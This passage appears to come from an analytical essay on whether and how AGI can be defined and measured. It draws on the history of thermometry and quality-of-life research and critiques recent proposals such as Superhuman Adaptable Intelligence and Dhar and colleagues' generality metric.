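AI researchers have been less careful about revising the goal. A correction should explain what was wrong with the old standard, just as thermoscope readings help explain why the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other. Dropping chess as a sign of general intelligence meets this requirement, because Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence. Dropping coffee-making does not, because slow progress in robotics prompted the change.

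The greatest difference from measuring temperature is that developers train AI systems for whichever tests matter, whereas water does not get hotter or colder when scientists switch from mercury to air thermometers. The field's idea of ability may then shift towards those tests, as in Hacking's looping effects. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) cites research on a similar effect outside AI. When institutions organise their work around a standard measure, such as a university ranking, the measure gradually becomes part of what it is supposed to measure.

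This problem affects the field as a whole, but not a model that has finished training. A model from 2025 cannot have been trained for a test written in 2026, unless someone has since changed the model. Researchers could therefore do Regnault's kind of work on a collection of older models by giving them new tests, finding out which tests agree and repairing the ones that do not. Models that anyone can download would suit this best, because companies can alter or withdraw the others. Unlike the water whose temperature physicists measured, new models can be adapted to the tests. Once developers started training them for the same tests, the results would become less reliable, so researchers would have to repeat the work for each generation.

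### Concepts that may never settle

Quality-of-life researchers face a similar circle. They can ask whether a questionnaire measures quality of life, or define quality of life as whatever the best questionnaires agree on. Tal, drawing on two philosophers, doubts that repeated refinement will settle the matter as it did for temperature. Alexandrova argued in 2008 that the validity of such a measure depends on ethical considerations, which vary with context, as well as on stable results. McClimans argued in 2010 that the questions are unavoidably open to interpretation, and that this openness helps researchers learn what matters to respondents.

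For example, a question about climbing stairs may be a good way to track someone's recovery from a knee operation, but it is a poor guide to the life of a contented person who has always used a wheelchair. The questionnaire could give both people the same scores every year and still measure one of them wrongly.

In *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, Cupples compares temperature with quality of life. Epistemic iteration eventually gave temperature a standard meaning and definite values, whereas new situations will always raise new questions about quality of life. *Measurement, Hermeneutics and Standardization* goes further, arguing that all measurement continues to involve interpretation and that standardisation is only temporary.

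Intelligence seems closer to quality of life than to temperature. *Unsocial Intelligence* calls it a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so calling a behaviour intelligent partly means calling it good. The paper finds such judgments throughout definitions of AGI, for example in whether they include physical work or treat intelligence as belonging to individuals rather than groups. Definitions also differ on whether an intelligent agent only pursues the goals it has or can also judge which goals are worth pursuing. Experiments that test whether a machine questions its instructions cannot settle whether people should want a machine that does.

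A defender of iteration can reply that partial convergence is often enough. Two doctors who disagree about what makes a life go well can still both recommend a drug that reduces pain, helps patients walk and has no bad effects. Similarly, GPT-5 scored at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, so people could see which model was better without agreeing on how to weight the domains. METR's time horizons have converged in another way, because the assumptions that make the estimate for a single model so uncertain hardly affect the doubling time.

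This reply is convincing for individual abilities and for trends. It does not help when one model is better at mathematics and another at office work, or when a contract requires a yes-or-no answer on whether a system is AGI. Iteration could keep improving the measures of memory or planning while people still disagreed about which combination of abilities counts as AGI.

### The case against AGI as a goal

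If that disagreement is likely to last, researchers may be better off without the goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" in choosing research goals and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: vague goals make claims hard to refute, and researchers can present loose exploration as if it had tested a hypothesis.
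- Presuming value-neutrality: definitions such as Legg and Hutter's look purely technical but contain judgments about what is worth doing.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck determines the goal, as when researchers compete for the top score on a popular benchmark.
- Generality debt: developers promise a general system and put off deciding what it is for.
- Normalised exclusion: a few companies with enormous computing power set the direction, with little input from other disciplines or from the people affected.

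Their remedies are to state goals much more specifically, to pursue many different goals, and to involve more people in choosing them. They concede that a better definition of AGI might reduce some of the problems, and credit "Levels of AGI" with making hidden disagreements explicit. But they point out that people often want AGI as a goal because it would unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also think the word has so much cultural meaning that careful definitions cannot prevent the hype. Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era", which came without a definition, is a good example of what worries them.

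The paper makes a better case that these problems exist than that AGI is responsible for them. For example, researchers competed for top scores on ImageNet, a benchmark that only required labelling photographs. It would help to check whether work is less rigorous in areas of AI research where people often invoke AGI than in areas where they rarely do.

Specific goals can still reduce the circularity. If the goal is to find cancer in medical scans, doctors can check a program's answers against biopsies, which do not rely on any theory of machine intelligence. The goal and the measure are then separate enough that the measure could turn out to be wrong.

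For anyone who still wants one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This aim is attractive but has the same difficulty as quality of life. A company could measure benefit by how satisfied its users are, train its models to please them, and report that humanity was benefiting more each year. Their answer is to let the people affected take part in the decisions and to hold developers to account. That would make the choice of goal more legitimate, but those making the decisions would still need a way to tell whether people were better off.

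### Replacing generality with adaptability

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would keep a single goal but change what it is. They call common definitions of AGI circular because people define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of generality. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers can play far better, so Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that people overlook this because they share his limitations.

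Demis Hassabis objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These positions are compatible, since Hassabis is setting aside the practical limits that his critics point to.

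Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This avoids testing an endless list of skills and makes learning central, as Chollet's definition does.

But researchers have to measure the speed of learning on particular tasks. The definition includes tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", and Goldfeder and colleagues leave the meaning of utility to others. They consider it largely separate from their argument, but it can determine which system is ahead. If one system learns to design a new kind of material in a day and to predict earthquakes in a year, while another does the reverse, the one that learns the more useful task faster is closer to SAI. If developers decide what is useful based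 on what their systems can soon learn, the measure will again determine the goal.

The proposal also depends on human performance more than it appears to. Goldfeder and colleagues oppose anchoring benchmarks to human ability, but judging whether a system exceeds humans at a task requires knowing how well humans do it. Measuring speed also requires choosing a unit, as Astra showed on ARC-AGI-3 by using few moves but incurring high costs.

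Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation has weakened since they made it. They expect a system built only to fold proteins to beat one that must also fold laundry, because resources are finite. That may still be true of two systems with the same budget, but GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks on the hardest tier of FrontierMath without being a mathematics specialist. They also argue that when a model generates text one piece at a time, its errors grow exponentially with length. But errors need not accumulate when a computer checks each step. For example, Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 17 million lines long in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct.

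### Keeping generality and dropping intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make nearly the opposite choice, wanting to measure generality and stop talking about intelligence. They distinguish the aim of building systems that do many tasks from the assumptions that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability and that a real inner quality called intelligence explains success.

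In their example, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and ends up with a robot that fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports, which may not exist. The first engineer can succeed without making either of the others' assumptions.

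Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance:

generality = average of f(t), over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's score on a task, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. Choosing Q can bring the circularity back. The first engineer knows which sports the robot has to play, but nobody has an agreed list of the tasks that a general AI should do. The paper asks evaluators to choose a "diverse and representative" sample. A sample has to be representative of some larger collection of tasks, and choosing that collection means deciding what general ability includes.

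The paper also tries to prove that testing more tasks gives a better estimate of generality. The claim is true if evaluators draw the tasks at random from Q, but the proof overstates the benefit by treating extra trials on the same tasks as almost as useful as new tasks. Evaluators who watched a robot play a million games each of handball, badminton and polo would still learn little about whether it could play tennis.

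Dhar and colleagues add a second measure of generality because two models with the same average can differ greatly, since one might fail at easy tasks and the other only at hard ones. The second measure is based on how closely a model's successes cluster on a scale of difficulty. Used alone, it gives a strange result. If one system succeeds at every task up to difficulty 1 and another at every task up to difficulty 10, the first is about 30 times as general by this formula, because its successes cover a narrower range. The measure is useful only alongside another that shows how difficult a task the system can manage.

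Still, dropping the claim about an inner quality removes a dispute that test scores are unlikely to settle. Researchers can keep making predictions from the common factor behind benchmark scores, which predicted METR's time horizons better than single benchmarks did, without deciding whether that factor is intelligence. Dhar and colleagues also report that ARC scores were a poor guide to rankings on LMArena, where users choose the answer they prefer. This is evidence against using ARC to predict what users like, but weaker evidence about whether it measures intelligence, because people do not always prefer the more intelligent answer.

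### When unclear borders start to matter

Someone has to decide which tasks or benefits count for all these replacements, so the vagueness of AGI is not enough reason to prefer them. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region whose borders matter only when one is near them. A driver going from Paris to the Alps can be sure at Dijon of being closer without knowing exactly where the Alps begin. The border matters in the foothills, for instance if a hotel charges extra for being in the Alps.

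Different definitions of AGI describe separate goals rather than a single goal with a blurred border, and the differences between them matter more as AI gets closer. Similarly, two towns 10 km apart are in almost the same direction for a traveller 1,000 km from both, about half a degree apart, but 60 degrees apart for a traveller 10 km from both. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was progress under nearly every definition. By the autumn of 2026, the leading models were harder to rank. GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the mathematical version of Epoch AI's index but behind it on the software version.

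Disagreement as systems get close to AGI therefore does not show that the concept was empty. An empty concept would not have helped when systems were further away either, and people would have had no reason to agree that GPT-5 was nearer to AGI than GPT-4. Their agreement that early systems were not AGI is weaker evidence that the concept has content, because they would say the same about a goal that nothing could reach.

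But Irving's comparison makes AGI look better defined than it is. The Alps existed before anyone mapped them, whereas people still disagree about whether any AGI exists. People have also been wrong about which direction leads to AGI. Researchers who followed Hofstadter's guess about chess would have ended up far from it.

The comparison also supports part of the case for dropping AGI. If the exact position of a border matters most when you are near it, and today's models are close to AGI by some definitions, then people making decisions now need more specific terms. An employer needs to know whether a model can finish a particular job without supervision, and a regulator might need to know whether it can design its own successor. "AGI" can remain a convenient name for the general direction of research, but the term doesn't settle either question. Microsoft and OpenAI's latest agreement already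 uses more specific terms, since its payments depend on dates and a cap rather than on whether anyone has built an AGI.
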